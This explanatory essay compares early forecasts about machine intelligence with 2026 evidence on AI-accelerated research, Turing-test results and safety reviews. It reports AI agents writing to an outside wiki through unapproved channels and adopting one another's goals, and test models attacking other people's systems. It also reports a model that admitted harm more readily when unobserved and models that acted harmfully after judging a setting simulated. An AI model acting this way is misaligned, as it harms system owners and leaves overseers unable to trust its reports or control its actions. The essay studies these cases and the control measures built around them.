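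Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each step of a proof. Skill at proving theorems doesn't give a machine power over anyone. The arguments of Turing and Good depend more on whether machines are becoming skilled at building better machines.

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

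Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on a combined index of test scores. Other analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

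Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. But he reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

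The intelligence explosion that Good described would require the pace to keep rising, and a doubling between the two periods METR compared is not enough to show that. Still, the idea that machines would help design their successors was pure speculation in 1965, and a company's records now contain evidence of it.

Turing also expected machines to talk to one another. In September 2026, researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had been writing to outside websites and that it had not told the public.

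According to OpenAI, agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated through unapproved channels and adopted goals from one another. Turing had imagined machines sharing ideas. If they also share goals, a person who gives one agent a careful instruction can't be sure the agent will still follow it after talking to others. In each of Anthropic's incidents, though, a single model was working alone.

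### What came out, and who put it in

Samuel replied to Wiener that nothing comes out of a machine unless people have put it in. If this means only that a machine's behaviour follows from its instructions and data, it is as true of Claude as it was of Samuel's draughts program. It also has some practical value. When Anthropic trained a model on more exercises designed to teach good conduct, the model's reasoning was less slanted on a test it had not trained on.

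The old reply is false if it means that the makers know what they have put in. Anthropic examined its training data and its models as far back as the Claude 4 series and could not find a definite source for the way Mythos 5 reasoned. Its tests before release had given no indication of anything so serious. Nobody had thought to try an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and that the model could not solve within the rules.

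OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar surprise. A model for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had not covered, while only a limited group of staff was using it. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access. Wiener had predicted this kind of surprise in 1960, when he wrote that designers of learning machines would lose "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

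Samuel might not have been surprised either, because he made an exception for neural nets. Claude and OpenAI's models are neural nets, with far more connections than the flatworm-sized ones he dismissed. He didn't mean his refutation to cover neural nets, so people can't fairly use it against warnings about present AI.

His claim that machines have no will of their own has held up better. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the task people had set, no attempt to hide what the model had done and no attempt to escape supervision. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked other people's systems only after it had tried and failed to abandon its task. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, but that may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

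One of Anthropic's findings fits Samuel's picture less well. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more likely to admit that it might have done harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This doesn't show that the model wants anything. But anyone who relies on a machine's account of its own actions needs that account to be the same whoever sees it, as a thermostat's reading is.

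### Checking the dates

The old forecasts about timing missed in both directions:

| Forecast | When due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: after five minutes, an average questioner will have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person | About 2000 | True by 2025, so about 25 years late |
| Turing, 1951: machines may overtake people | Within a millennium | Still open |
| Turing, 1952: at least 100 years before a computer passes his test | 2052 or later | Probably much too cautious |
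| Wiener's colleagues, 1960: a computer will play master chess in 10 to 25 years | 1970 to 1985 | Right: a computer called Belle earned the US title of master in 1983 |

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's test with 126 students and 158 people from an online panel. In each game, a questioner exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. Questioners chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of its games.

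To achieve this, GPT-4.5 needed instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that character, it won only 36% of the time. Jones and Bergen don't count the 36% result as a robust pass, because the students could usually tell it from a person.

In 1950 Turing set a lower bar by forecasting that questioners would have at most a 70% chance of being right, so a machine would need to win only 30% of its games. GPT-4.5 did that even without a character to play. Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen included as a check, won only 23%.

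It is less certain that GPT-4.5 has passed the test Turing had in mind in 1952. He was discussing a contest in which questioners could ask anything, and a determined expert with an afternoon is harder to fool than a student with five minutes. In the 2025 experiment, 61% of the games included small talk, which is easy to imitate. Questioners did best when they said something strange or tried known tricks for getting round a chatbot's instructions, but few did. Even so, 2052 is a long way off, and AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4.5.

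In a 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog, a writer collected alarmed lines from early newspaper coverage and endorsed Turing's cautious forecasts. Given the progress of AI since 1952, the writer saw "no reason to doubt his predictions", and thought the time to plan for either a dystopia or a utopia was far off, if it ever came. By 2025 a computer had passed a standard version of Turing's test. People often cite failed forecasts of doom against those who warn about AI, but this reassuring forecast also failed, even though the writer knew the history well.

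But a machine can pass for a person in a short conversation without being dangerous. The post also cites Turing's opinion that the prospect of machines superseding people was "remote", and the test results don't refute that. Wiener's argument doesn't depend on those results, because his war game machine couldn't have held a conversation.

### Why the harm has stayed small

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people want). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

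METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict in November about the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This is real evidence against the more frightening claims, because METR had access to material the public can't see and was willing to criticise Anthropic. But limited capability is only temporarily reassuring. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach what it calls "critical" hacking ability. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An AI would need this ability, among others, to do what Amodei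 warned of later that month.

Better behaviour could make up for greater ability, and there is some sign that behaviour is improving. Anthropic built a replica of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had done the most damage. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic had run the original exercises without the protections it puts on its released models. It found that one of these, a filter against hacking, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

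Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest case for calm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring, limits on access and failsafe devices. In reply to Wiener, they argue that a system will have to work reliably on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. A system that takes orders too literally will fail at that stage, and its owners will redesign it or switch it off.

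Much of what happened in 2026 fits their view. The worst-behaved models were mostly in tests or in training. The companies responded with better isolation, more monitoring and a faster off switch, all of which engineers in other industries would recognise. OpenAI also accepted weeks of delay, though people who expect competition to drive out caution might have predicted otherwise.

Their answer to Wiener has fared less well, because it relies on bad behaviour showing up in testing while the stakes are low. Anthropic's usual checks on Mythos 5 gave no warning. Tests may also be getting harder to interpret. In Anthropic's replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% doesn't show how often they would do the same to a real company.

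OpenAI has drawn a stricter conclusion than Narayanan and Kapoor. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that nobody should continue a frontier training run based on reinforcement learning without structured documents on its safety. Ideally these would amount to a "safety case", an argument from evidence of the kind other dangerous industries have to make. But the company admits that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.
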